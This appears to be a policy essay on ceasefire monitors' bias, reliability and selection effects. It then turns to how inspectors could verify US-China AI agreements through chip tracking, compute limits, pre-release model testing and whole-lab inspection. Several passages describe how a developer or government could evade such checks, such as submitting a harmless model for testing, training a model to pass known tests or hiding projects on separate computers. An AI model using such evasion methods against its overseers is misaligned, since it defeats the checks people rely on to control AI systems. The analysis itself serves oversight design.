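A neutral mediator that only wants to prevent a war has the same problem as Haig, as Kydd shows with a bargaining game. The first state holds 60% of a disputed territory. The second holds 40% and could expect to win 60% in a war, but fighting would also harm it, and the first state does not know how much. At the start, there is an even chance that the second state would rather fight than keep its 40%. The mediator has extra information about this, but it is wrong 40% of the time.

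Suppose the mediator's information suggests that the second state will not fight. With the values Kydd uses in his illustrations, an honest report would lead the first state to offer 50% of the territory, leaving a 20% chance of war. If the mediator lied and called the second state determined, the first state would offer about 58%, and the chance of war would fall to about 3%. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always call the second state determined, and the first state will learn to ignore it.

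A mediator that also wants the first state to keep territory has a reason not to raise false alarms. With the same parameter values, and if war would be as bad for the mediator as for the first state, the mediator will refrain from false alarms only if it cares about the territory at least 78% as much as the first state does. But if it cares more than about 1.4 times as much, it will hide real dangers to discourage the first state from making concessions. According to Kydd, one reason good mediators are rare is that the more closely a country sides with one party, the less it may know about the other.

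*When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) examines mediators who try to persuade two parties that they can trust each other. Kydd again assumed that mediators don't value honesty for its own sake, and found that they can still be credible under certain conditions. The earlier model suggests one danger, which is that a mediator who gains from any cooperation, even with a cheat, will vouch for everybody.

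### How monitors differ from mediators

In Kydd's 2003 model, a mediator predicts what a government will do, and a prediction about a government's resolve is hard to check. A monitor usually reports what a government has already done. It can support its reports with photographs, serial numbers or sensor records, and the parties can compare years of reports with what they know from their own sources. An honest monitor from a partial country can therefore earn trust in a way that a mediator who gives a single warning cannot.

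A mediator who only wants peace exaggerates the danger of war, but a monitor who only wants to preserve a ceasefire may be tempted to play down violations, because reporting them could provoke retaliation. The other side could believe such a monitor when it reports a violation, but not when it reports that there were none. Norway faced this temptation in Sri Lanka, where it led the monitors and also mediated the talks.

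Applied to monitoring, Calvert's and Kydd's arguments both suggest that a government worried about cheating has good reason to believe an assurance from a monitor on its own side, because that monitor would have been glad to report a violation.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has broken a limit on its weapons. Three monitors could inspect it:

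- A neutral monitor reports 80% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where the state has complied.
- A monitor friendly to the inspected state reports 30% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of compliant cases.
- A monitor hostile to the inspected state reports 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 40% of compliant cases.

In 1,000 such inspections, the state would have cheated in 300 and complied in 700. The neutral monitor would report 240 of the 300 violations and raise 35 false alarms. So 240 of its 275 accusations, or 87%, would be correct. It would also give 725 clean reports, 60 of which (8%) would miss a violation. The same calculation for all three gives:

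| Monitor | Chance of a violation after an accusation | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 87% | 8% |
| Friendly to the inspected state | 93% | 23% |
| Hostile to the inspected state | 50% | 3% |

A monitor's report is most informative when it goes against the monitor's known leaning, as when a friendly monitor accuses a state of cheating or a hostile one clears it. For example, the American civilians in the Sinai reported violations by Israel, which the United States supported.

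But the friendly monitor would make only 97 accusations and miss 210 violations. The neutral monitor would make the fewest mistakes, 95 against 217 for the friendly monitor and 295 for the hostile one. A government that had to choose one monitor and believe its reports should therefore normally prefer the neutral one. It should choose differently only if one kind of mistake does more than about five times as much harm as the other. It should then prefer the hostile monitor if missed violations are worse, and the friendly monitor if false accusations are worse.

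This assumes that the reader knows which way the monitor leans. A government that mistook the hostile monitor for a neutral one would think an accusation 87% likely to be true when the real figure was 50%. The fixed percentages also leave out strategy, since a monitor who wanted to protect a state could report a few trivial violations to look fair and stay silent about a serious one.

Neutrality is also less useful without good access. If the host restricted the neutral monitor so much that it found only 40% of violations, the chance that a clean report had missed a violation would rise from 8% to 21%, almost as high as for the friendly monitor. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, recommends that a neutral monitoring mission have sources of information independent of the parties.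 The report compares sensors and drones to better binoculars for a referee.

### Panels that have to agree

Rivals can also put monitors with opposite leanings on one panel. Suppose the friendly and hostile monitors from the example judge each case independently, and the panel reports a violation only if both find one. Its accusations would be correct 97% of the time, more often than those of any of the three monitors alone. But the panel would report only about 86 of the 300 violations, and when it reported none, the chance of a violation would still be 24%, down from 30%.

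If the friendly monitor's government told him to block every accusation, the panel would report nothing and its silence would carry no information. The commission in Korea came close to this when it sent no report on the fighter planes at Uiju.

Adding the neutral monitor and letting a majority decide would make the panel much more useful. It would report 83% of violations and raise false alarms in about 2% of compliant cases, both better than the neutral monitor alone. This is because the neutral and hostile monitors usually both notice cheating, and two members rarely make the same false accusation against a state that has complied. The result supports the Indochina negotiators' decision to add India as a third member.

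The calculation is too optimistic for most real panels, because their members rarely judge independently. They travel together and often read the same documents from their host, so the same deception may fool all three. Publishing each member's findings would help even where the panel had to be unanimous, since readers could then see when a member had reported against the side it favored.

### Evidence on biased mediators

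Kydd's model predicts that a successful biased mediator will obtain concessions from the side it favours. He cites a test by Christopher Gelpi, who studied mediation by state leaders in international crises between 1918 and 1988. Gelpi found that the state challenging the status quo did worse when it was allied with the mediator, and the effect was large and statistically significant. Kydd also cites Patrick Regan's finding that conflicts with neutral outside interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones.

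Both findings fit the idea that partial outsiders can be effective, but they are weak evidence about monitors because neither study's outcome shows whether the outsider's statements were true. Gelpi measured how well a state did in a crisis, which could reflect an ally's pressure as much as its credibility. Regan measured how long conflicts lasted, and an outsider that takes sides can shorten a war by helping one side win.

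### Why raw comparisons mislead

Comparing ceasefires that had monitors with those that did not can give a wrong estimate of the monitors' effect, because the conflicts that monitors go to may differ from the ones they don't. This problem is known as selection. Suppose there are 100 easy ceasefires and 100 hard ones. Without monitors, 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones would last, and monitors would raise each figure by ten percentage points.

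If monitors go mainly where the danger is greatest, to 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones, 50% of the monitored ceasefires will last, compared with 70% of the others. A careless researcher would conclude that monitors do harm. If monitors instead go mainly where both parties already want peace, to 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones, 80% of the monitored ceasefires will last, compared with 40% of the others. That 40-point gap is four times the true effect. These figures are also invented.

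The second kind of selection probably affects monitors who need the host's consent more than the first does, since a government planning to resume a war has less reason to let them in. But mediators and the UN may try hardest to send monitors where they expect trouble, so the direction of the overall error is hard to know in advance.

The political scientist Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), addressed this problem for civil wars. She first studied where international personnel tended to go, then compared how long peace lasted with and without them, controlling for conditions that might affect both their deployment and the difficulty of keeping the peace. She concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to stability. This result covers peacekeepers in general, many of whom do more than monitor, and it depends on having measured the conditions that matter.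 Some of these, such as whether a leader intends to keep a promise, cannot be observed directly, unlike a war's cost or an army's strength.

Her earlier article on wars between states is closer to the case of two rival governments. It tested the objection that strong ceasefire agreements merely appear where war was unlikely to resume anyway. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will break down at each point, given that it has lasted until then. After controlling for factors including how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and the two sides' relative strength, she found that stronger agreements still made peace more durable. The provisions that mattered included demilitarised zones, peacekeeping, explicit guarantees by third parties and joint commissions for settling disputes.

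In 2025, Charap and colleagues reviewed the research on ceasefires after wars between states, and Fortna was one of the reviewers of their paper. They found that peace tended to last longer where third parties monitored the ceasefire. They also found that it may last longer where the two armies inspect each other, so the literature does not show that outsiders are necessary. At one point they call effective third-party monitoring essential for a ceasefire's success, which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support. They are more cautious about third-party guarantees because there are very few cases to compare.

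### What the newer data cover

Until recently, research on ceasefires in civil wars consisted largely of case studies and practical guidance, according to the abstract of *Ceasefires in Civil Conflict*, the introduction to a set of journal articles. A ceasefire dataset by Clayton and colleagues has since made statistical comparison easier. It covers 109 civil conflicts in 66 countries, but it ends in 2020 and excludes wars between states. In *UCDP*, a news release about Uppsala University's conflict data, Gunnarsson (2026) reported a record number of conflicts between states.

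The peace agreement database PA-X (2026) is more up to date. Its April 2026 version has 2,257 agreements, 113 of them new, from more than 170 peace processes between 1990 and the end of 2025. It now includes some local agreements unconnected to any conflict with more than 25 battle deaths, and a researcher who did not exclude these might mistake the broader definition for a rise in peacemaking. A larger collection also doesn't remove the selection problem, because the parties still decide which agreements have monitors.

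Researchers must also decide what counts as success. Two armies may stop fighting each other while armed groups continue to kill civilians. Gunnarsson reports that about 76,500 people died in 2025 from what Uppsala calls one-sided violence, more than five times as many as the year before. In a student paper, Yamada (2026) combines the civil war ceasefire data with Uppsala's records of violence to examine whether ceasefires change violence beyond the direct fighting. Measuring only how long a ceasefire lasts would miss such a change.

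### When monitoring provokes violations

Statistical studies usually assume that monitors either reduce violations or have no effect. Verjee's 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Gothenburg, *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, argues that monitors can also provoke violations. It draws on more than 100 interviews, archives and other documents from Kosovo, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Ukraine.

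Verjee accepts that ceasefires with monitors generally last longer. But he argues that monitors also give the parties a new audience, so an army may break the rules to send a message. It may want to test how much the monitors can detect, for instance, or whether anyone will punish it for an incident they report. Drones and cameras also give the parties something new to resist, as the jamming of the mission's drones in Ukraine showed.

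His interviews and documents can show how this happens but not how often, or whether the extra violations outweigh those that monitors prevent. The possibility still makes statistics harder to interpret, because a rise in reported violations could mean that the parties are cheating more, that monitors are detecting more, or that the parties are reacting to the monitors. Conciliation Resources' *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) warns that ceasefires, monitoring methods and local conditions vary too much to support standard advice on what works.

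### The missing evidence on nationality

None of these studies isolates the effect of monitors' nationality. A good test would compare missions that had the same access, equipment and voting rules but staff from different countries. It would also need an independent record of violations, since a mission might report few violations either because its monitors were lenient or because the host complied.

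Real missions usually differ in several of these ways at once. American monitors in the Sinai had sensors, reconnaissance aircraft and their government's influence over both sides, so their success does not show that Swiss or Swedish monitors would have failed there. The parties also help choose the monitors' nationality, which brings back the selection problem. If missions from neutral states lasted longer, this might be because rivals who can agree on a neutral state already get on better than rivals who cannot.

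## What inspectors of American and Chinese AI would have to check

The United States and China have agreed to talks about AI but not to inspections of it. Monitors in the Sinai could report an extra tank because a treaty limited how many Egypt could keep there. Washington and Beijing have not yet set a limit on AI that anyone could check.

### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials held a first session during trade talks in the United States, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in September. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the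 two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The White House described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) Neither government's account mentioned inspections. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

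Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during new friction over American limits on chip exports (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). There seem to be no reports of a separate round of the AI dialogue that month.

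Bessent described a more specific agreement, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Even with a clear definition, compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector might find an officer's signature on an order but be unable to tell whether the officer had considered the decision or simply approved a computer's recommendation.

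### Views on outside scrutiny

Trump has been reluctant to let China see American AI. In September he claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead and said, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi has also said that AI must always remain under human control. His position is friendlier to cooperation than Trump's, but it is not an offer to admit inspectors to Chinese companies.

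American companies have accepted some scrutiny at home. Six, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Beijing would have little reason to rely on an auditor that an American company chose and paid. But companies that keep orderly records for an auditor could more easily show them to an inspector later.

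Outside government, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommended limited exchanges on emerging threats and on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. In November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers went further, discussing in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the two countries could turn general goals into claims that each could check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They acknowledged that some of the available methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both sides would accept will take more research and testing.

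*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists contributors from more than twenty institutions, including Stanford, Harvard and the Technion in Israel. The analysis below relies mainly on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) because it examines how the United States and China might verify three commitments of increasing difficulty. It assumes that a cheating government would use all the skill and money available to it.

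### Keeping declared chips in place

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Suppose China declares 40,000 AI chips at one site. Inspectors could visit, count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the declaration and install cameras to record anyone who removed chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could start immediately. The inspectors would need access to the building and enough technical knowledge to recognise an AI chip inside a server, but would not need to see any software.

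Chips could also report their own location. A chip would hold a secret digital key and use it to sign replies to servers in known places. If a server in Shanghai received a signed reply within five milliseconds of its request, the chip could be no more than 750 kilometres away, because a signal cannot travel there and back faster than light. A cheat could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer.

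This method would spare the host a visit and might reveal only the chip's general location. But someone who extracted the key could put it in another device in Shanghai and move the real chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that chips would need better tamper protection before governments could rely on them.

Neither method finds chips that nobody declared. For those, inspectors would need the manufacturers' production and sales records. If the records showed that a country had received a million chips and it had declared 940,000, the other 60,000 might be broken, in transit or hidden. They would be only 6% of the total but could fill twelve secret data centres with 5,000 chips each. Inspectors would have to ask for proof that the missing chips had failed, so companies would need to keep broken chips or record their destruction.

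Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips. The Korean commission had a harder task, since weapons could reach the North by routes that avoided its five ports. But China is trying to build its own chip industry, as Bessent acknowledged in November. American export records would not cover chips made in China, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

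Some of the relevant chips are in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. An agreement that covered only sites in the United States and China would miss a Chinese model trained in one of these data centres. Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Such a ban would simplify inspection, because fewer governments would have to consent.

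### Limiting the size of a training run

A company trains a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, abbreviated as FLOP. A limit on this number is easy to write down but hard to check, because inspectors cannot tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

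Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which achieve 40% of that in practice. Together they would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and reach the limit in 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore calculate how soon it could break the rule.

Inspectors would next have to account for how the site used its chips. A run of that size would take about 6.9 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour is a chip-hour). The data centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator can prove that 5 million of them were used to answer customers' questions, the remaining 2.2 million are too few for a violation. But after three months, the unexplained hours would add up to 6.6 million, which is almost enough. Four similar data centres working together would have enough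 unexplained hours in one month.

The operator would keep a registry of its jobs, and inspectors would have to check that the entries were true. They could rerun a random sample of the jobs and compare the results. If 5% of the entries were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, provided the operator could not alter the registry after learning which entries the inspectors had chosen. The inspectors would need engineers who understand how companies train models.

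Inspectors would also need the operator's code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning the jobs in a data centre that both governments trust to keep this material secret, but they admit that this would be difficult to arrange. They also doubt that measuring only something harmless, such as electricity use, would be enough, because a government could disguise a forbidden run as ordinary work.

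A more promising method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. During a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange the adjustments they have calculated for the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each is about 200 gigabytes. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions, since a page of text takes only a few kilobytes, but it could not efficiently join a large training run.

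Inspectors would need to see and continuously monitor the cables and network equipment, but they would not have to read any code. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which weakens this approach. These methods could allow a government to spread a forbidden training run across many sites of about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

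Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each chip to check that the contents of its memory matched the declared job. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could take less than two years to design and test, and that companies could then fit it to existing chips. But both governments would have to trust the device. China might suspect that a processor designed in the United States could spy on it or shut its chips down, and Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Egypt and Israel accepted sensors in the Sinai partly because the devices were simple enough for both to understand.

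Even if inspectors counted every operation, a fixed limit would allow more dangerous models each year, because improved methods let companies build equally capable models with fewer operations. Companies also improve models through post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Scher and Thiergart expected that future agreements might have to cover post-training too.

### Testing a model before its release

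Bessent hoped to exchange methods for testing models, and a later agreement could require each new model to pass certain tests before release. In one such test, experts might ask a model to help plan a biological attack and record whether it gave useful answers. The inspectors would need specialists in biology, computer security and test design.

Inspectors would first have to make sure they were testing the right model, because a company could submit a harmless version and release a more capable one. They could calculate a digital fingerprint of the submitted model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. They would have to repeat the comparison because companies often update their models after release.

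The developer will not want to hand over the weights, since anyone who had them could run the model. The inspectors may want to keep their questions secret, because some concern dangerous weapons and because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. A trusted execution environment could protect both the weights and the questions. This is a sealed area of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Versions already exist on chips from the American company Nvidia, but Scher and Thiergart warn that they may not withstand an attack by a powerful government.

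The tests are a greater limitation. The science of testing models is still young, and a model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may succeed when a user phrases the request differently or gives it better tools. Inspectors would also learn nothing from a pass about models the company had not submitted. If the rule applied only before public release, a company or an army could use an untested model internally.

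Interviews could fill some of these gaps. An engineer can tell inspectors about a secret model even if every document they see is in order. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower protections are likely to work for many kinds of commitment. But the engineer would be taking a serious risk, especially in China. The government could punish him after the inspectors left, much as Russian-controlled authorities detained the OSCE's local staff in Ukraine.

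### Inspecting a whole company

Most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart examined will take years to develop, but the two researchers point out that inspectors with more access could often do without them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary published in August, takes this idea much further. Under what it calls whole-lab inspection, American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones.

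The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read, but not change, the company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes, so the inspectors would not need a new monitoring system. They could use AI programs to search the records for anything suspicious.

Suppose a company has promised not to train its models to be better at programming. An inspector notices that a job labeled "medical diagnosis" has occupied 8,000 chips for nine days. She could not detect a violation by counting chips alone, so she reads the code, finds that the training data consist of programming exercises, and asks the engineers who started the job to explain.

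With this access, inspectors could check much more detailed rules than a limit on operations. The proposal's main example is a restriction on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, on the grounds that they could produce more capable systems faster than people could supervise them. Inspectors could examine the jobs that used the most computing power and limit how long AI agents worked without human supervision.

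One response to the worry that inspectors would steal secrets is that mutual inspection would change little, because governments can already steal most of them. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe new discoveries on company message boards. Spies can bribe or threaten staff, and hackers can break into the companies or their suppliers.

This is partly true, particularly of general ideas, which may be hard to keep secret for long. But a spy usually gets only part of the information, some time after the event, and risks being caught. A resident inspector with the right to read all the code and messages would legally get a complete and current account. Read-only access would not prevent this, because the inspector could still remember or photograph the files.

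The exchange would also be unequal if one side were ahead. Trump cited the American lead as his reason for not opening up, and a government that believes it leads by a year will expect to give away more than it learns. It is hard to say how much of the lead depends on secrets. If Chinese companies are behind mainly because they have fewer advanced chips, as Bessent's remarks suggest, reading American code would help them less than Trump fears.

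Inspectors could use what they learned to do other kinds of harm, such as sabotage. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused inspection, the other could still slow its progress by sabotaging its training runs or chip suppliers. Someone who had spent a year reading a company's internal messages would know a great deal about how to do that. The company could keep its model weights on separate computers that inspectors could not reach, but hiding its methods would defeat the purpose of the inspection.

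The proposal also relies on records that the inspected side controls. A government could run a secret project on separate computers, with separate staff, and show the inspectors a genuine but incomplete set of logs. To find such projects, the proposal calls for comparing chip sales with declared chips and studying satellite pictures and electricity use. These checks would probably expose a very large project but might miss a small one. The inspectors at the Korean border station of Manpo had the same problem with train cargoes.

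Whole-lab inspection would therefore be a strong check on declared companies and a weaker one on a government determined to cheat. The proposal compares it to the visits American and Russian inspectors made to each other's bases to count nuclear warheads, but those inspectors did not read the other side's design files and internal correspondence.

Letting Chinese government inspectors work at OpenAI would also be very unpopular, and few American politicians would want to defend it.

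### Who would do the inspecting

Whole-lab inspection follows the usual practice in two-state arms control, where each side sends its own inspectors. Scher and Thiergart write about international inspectors visiting data centres, but focus on what the inspectors would check.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives outsiders a larger role. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and restricted some kinds of research. It would verify the limits partly by tracking chips. If one state suspected another of cheating, an international body would carry out a challenge inspection with a team that both states had approved.

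Under this rule, the inspectors' acceptability to both governments matters more than their neutrality. If Washington suspected a site in China, the team could include a Swede or a Japanese engineer as long as both governments agreed. Requiring both approvals should make it harder for either side to dismiss the findings, but it would also let China reject one name after another while it moved chips or deleted files. North Korea gained two days before the inspection at Uiju airfield, and a company could remove a lot of data in that time. The two governments could reduce this danger by approving a list of inspectors in advance.

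No one seems to have published a detailed plan for using inspectors from Switzerland, Singapore or another neutral country. Replacing Chinese inspectors with neutral ones would answer part of the objection to whole-lab inspection, because what the inspectors read would not go directly to a rival. But both governments would have to trust the inspectors and their employer to keep the secrets. Intelligence services from either side or a third country would have good reason to recruit the inspectors or break into their computers.

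### How AI differs from tanks and trains

An MFO observer who finds a tank in a zone where tanks are banned has found a violation. Finding a chip proves much less, because the same chip can answer customers' questions and take part in a forbidden training run on the same day. Both activities use electricity and give off heat, and they can look alike from outside the building.

A model is also much easier to hide than a weapon. One with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The monitors in Aceh could cut up a rebel's rifle and be certain that nobody would fire it again. But a company that deletes a forbidden model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy in another building or country.

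Weapons inspectors could often do their job without learning anything of much use to a competitor. An American who counted Egyptian tanks in the Sinai did not learn how to build one. But an inspector who studies how a company trains its models may be able to explain the method to another company from memory, even if guards search him when he leaves.

If inspectors are to do more than count chips, both governments will have to trust them with commercial and military secrets. This will be true until both governments trust devices that can check a chip's work without revealing the code.

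## Switzerland as a source of AI inspectors

Swiss officers have served in Korea since 1953, and Switzerland chaired the OSCE in 2026, so it is an obvious candidate to provide neutral inspectors. To inspect American and Chinese AI, it would need the trust of both governments and enough engineers who could understand what companies showed them.

### Neutrality in law and in policy

The legal duties of a neutral state are narrow and come from the Hague Conventions of 1907. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026), a neutral state must stay out of wars between other states, give the warring parties no military support and keep them off its territory. It must also treat them equally when private companies want to export military equipment. These duties do not apply to civil wars or to operations that the UN Security Council has authorised.

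The United States and China are not at war, so the law of neutrality puts few limits on how Switzerland treats them, beyond keeping it out of military alliances. Switzerland could buy American fighter jets and sanction a Chinese chip company without breaking that law. The government decides whether to do so under its neutrality policy, which it sets itself and can change.

Sanctions are part of that policy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland largely adopted the European Union's sanctions, according to *Neutrality initiative* (2026), an August press release from the Federal Council, the Swiss government. In the release, the government argued that sanctions are compatible with neutrality and that it should decide on them case by case. Switzerland still refuses to send weapons to Ukraine, because the law requires it to treat the two armies equally.

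### The vote of September 2026

Opponents of the sanctions collected about 130,000 signatures for a stricter neutrality rule in the constitution. It would have made neutrality "perpetual and armed" and banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have allowed Switzerland to impose sanctions on a warring state only if the UN had adopted them.

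The right-wing Swiss People's Party was the only major party in favour. Its former leader, the billionaire Christoph Blocher, spent 2 million francs on the campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. He argued that neutrality had kept Switzerland out of war for 200 years and that Russia now saw the country as a party to the conflict because of the sanctions. The government replied that neutrality had lasted because Switzerland had applied it flexibly and that military cooperation had to begin before a crisis.

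On 27 September, 70.15% of voters rejected the initiative. Cassis, the foreign minister, said this was not a vote against neutrality. Russia, which had urged the Swiss to vote yes, disagreed. Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy in Vienna, wrote that Switzerland was no longer neutral for Russia (Fakti.bg, *No bad feelings! For Russia, Switzerland is no longer a neutral country*). Russia's ambassador in Bern had said much the same in December 2025, complaining of steps towards NATO (Sputnik, *Supporters of Easing Swiss Arms Exports Rules Win at Referendum*, 2026).

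Cassis has claimed that Russia is the only country that doesn't consider Switzerland neutral, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Federal Council urges 'no' to neutrality vote*. He was campaigning at the time, and other governments may have private doubts.

The result also left the government free to sanction China, an issue that came up in the campaign. Blocher, whose family controls the chemical company EMS-Chemie, said China was a much more important market for it than Russia. Critics said the company could suffer if Western countries imposed sanctions over an attack on Taiwan, according to European Pravda's summary of a Swissinfo analysis. Under the rejected rule, Switzerland could have joined such sanctions only with the approval of the Security Council, where China has a veto. As things stand, Switzerland could join them while Swiss inspectors were working in a Chinese data centre,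 and China could then demand that the inspectors leave, as the Tamil Tigers did with monitors from the EU.

Two months later, 54.3% of voters agreed to ease the rules on arms exports. Swiss companies may now sell weapons to 36 partner countries even when those countries are in an international conflict, provided the sale gives no military advantage (The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*). The list includes the United States but not China. Any sale must still be compatible with neutrality (Fakti.bg's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports*), so the change would not let Switzerland arm one side in a war between the two, but China can still see that Switzerland does not list it as a partner.

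### Dependence on Washington

The United States can pressure Switzerland in several ways. In August 2025 Trump imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods. He agreed in November to cut it to 15%, after Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States by the end of 2028 (TRT World's *US cuts Swiss tariffs to 15% after Switzerland pledges $200B investment*). In June 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, went to Washington but could not get a commitment that the United States would keep to the deal. Swissinfo's *No breakthrough in Swiss-US trade dispute* (2026) reports that the United States was threatening additional tariffs of up to 12.5%.

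Switzerland also relies on American weapons. It has ordered five Patriot air defence systems and plans to buy about 30 F-35 fighters. In 2026 it paid 500 million francs in advance into the account that funds these purchases, partly because stopping payment might have cut off spare parts for its existing jets. Its head of procurement said, "The risk was too great for us," according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland makes CHF500m advance payment for US F‑35 jets*. The government is trying to reduce this dependence. After Washington delayed the Patriots by four to five years, the Swiss government began to consider a second air defence system, preferably built in Europe (Bloomberg's *Swiss Reduce F-35 Order to 30, Mull European Air Defense System* (2026)).

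American officials have not treated Switzerland as a close ally on AI. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 allies and partners import advanced AI chips freely. Switzerland was not on the list and would have faced a cap. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. If the US government was wary of selling Switzerland unlimited chips, it might also hesitate to let Swiss engineers read American AI companies' code.

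China could reasonably ask whether a Swiss government waiting for American spare parts would report an American violation. Egypt faced a similar problem in the Sinai, but the United States had its own reasons to be fair. Switzerland would be weaker than the United States, and its inspectors would need an employer that could protect them from pressure on their home government.

### What Beijing wants from Switzerland

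China has not echoed Russia's complaints. *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), a report on the September vote by the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Cassis at length and did not criticise the outcome. A month later, Xi Jinping received Parmelin in Beijing and called Switzerland an important partner in Europe, according to Global Times' *Xi meets German, Swiss presidents* (2026).

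The two presidents watched the signing of an updated trade agreement. It will gradually free 99.8% of Swiss exports to China from tariffs, up from 53.6%. Trade between the countries was worth about 33.5 billion francs in 2025, excluding gold and other precious goods, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Switzerland therefore has a lot to lose from a quarrel with either power.

China also expects something in return. On 23 November its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Cassis that he hoped Switzerland would oppose Taiwanese independence "with concrete actions" and help to resolve China's trade disputes with the EU. China did not say in its statement whether Cassis had promised anything on Taiwan, according to ABC Color's *China pide a Suiza acciones contra la "independencia de Taiwán"* (2026). A year earlier, Wang praised Switzerland's adherence to the one-China policy and called the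 two countries reliable friends, according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM calls for deeper China-Switzerland cooperation* (2025).

In the November talks, the ministers also discussed human rights, possible cooperation on mediation, and the opportunities and risks of AI, according to the Swiss account in cash.ch's *Cassis und Wang Yi ziehen Bilanz zu Beziehungen Schweiz-China*. Neither side's account mentions inspections. Friendly statements about trade are weak evidence that China would let Swiss engineers into its AI companies, but they do show that China's view of Swiss neutrality can't be inferred from Russia's.

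Technology controls could cause more friction. In 2024 ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, tightened its security checks on applicants from several countries, including China, to comply with export controls and sanctions. A Chinese official might doubt that a university that regards Chinese students as a security risk would provide impartial inspectors.

### Crypto AG

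For decades, Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which used them to encrypt messages to their embassies and armies. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had its engineers weaken the encryption in many of the machines, so that messages looked secure but the two agencies could read them much more easily.

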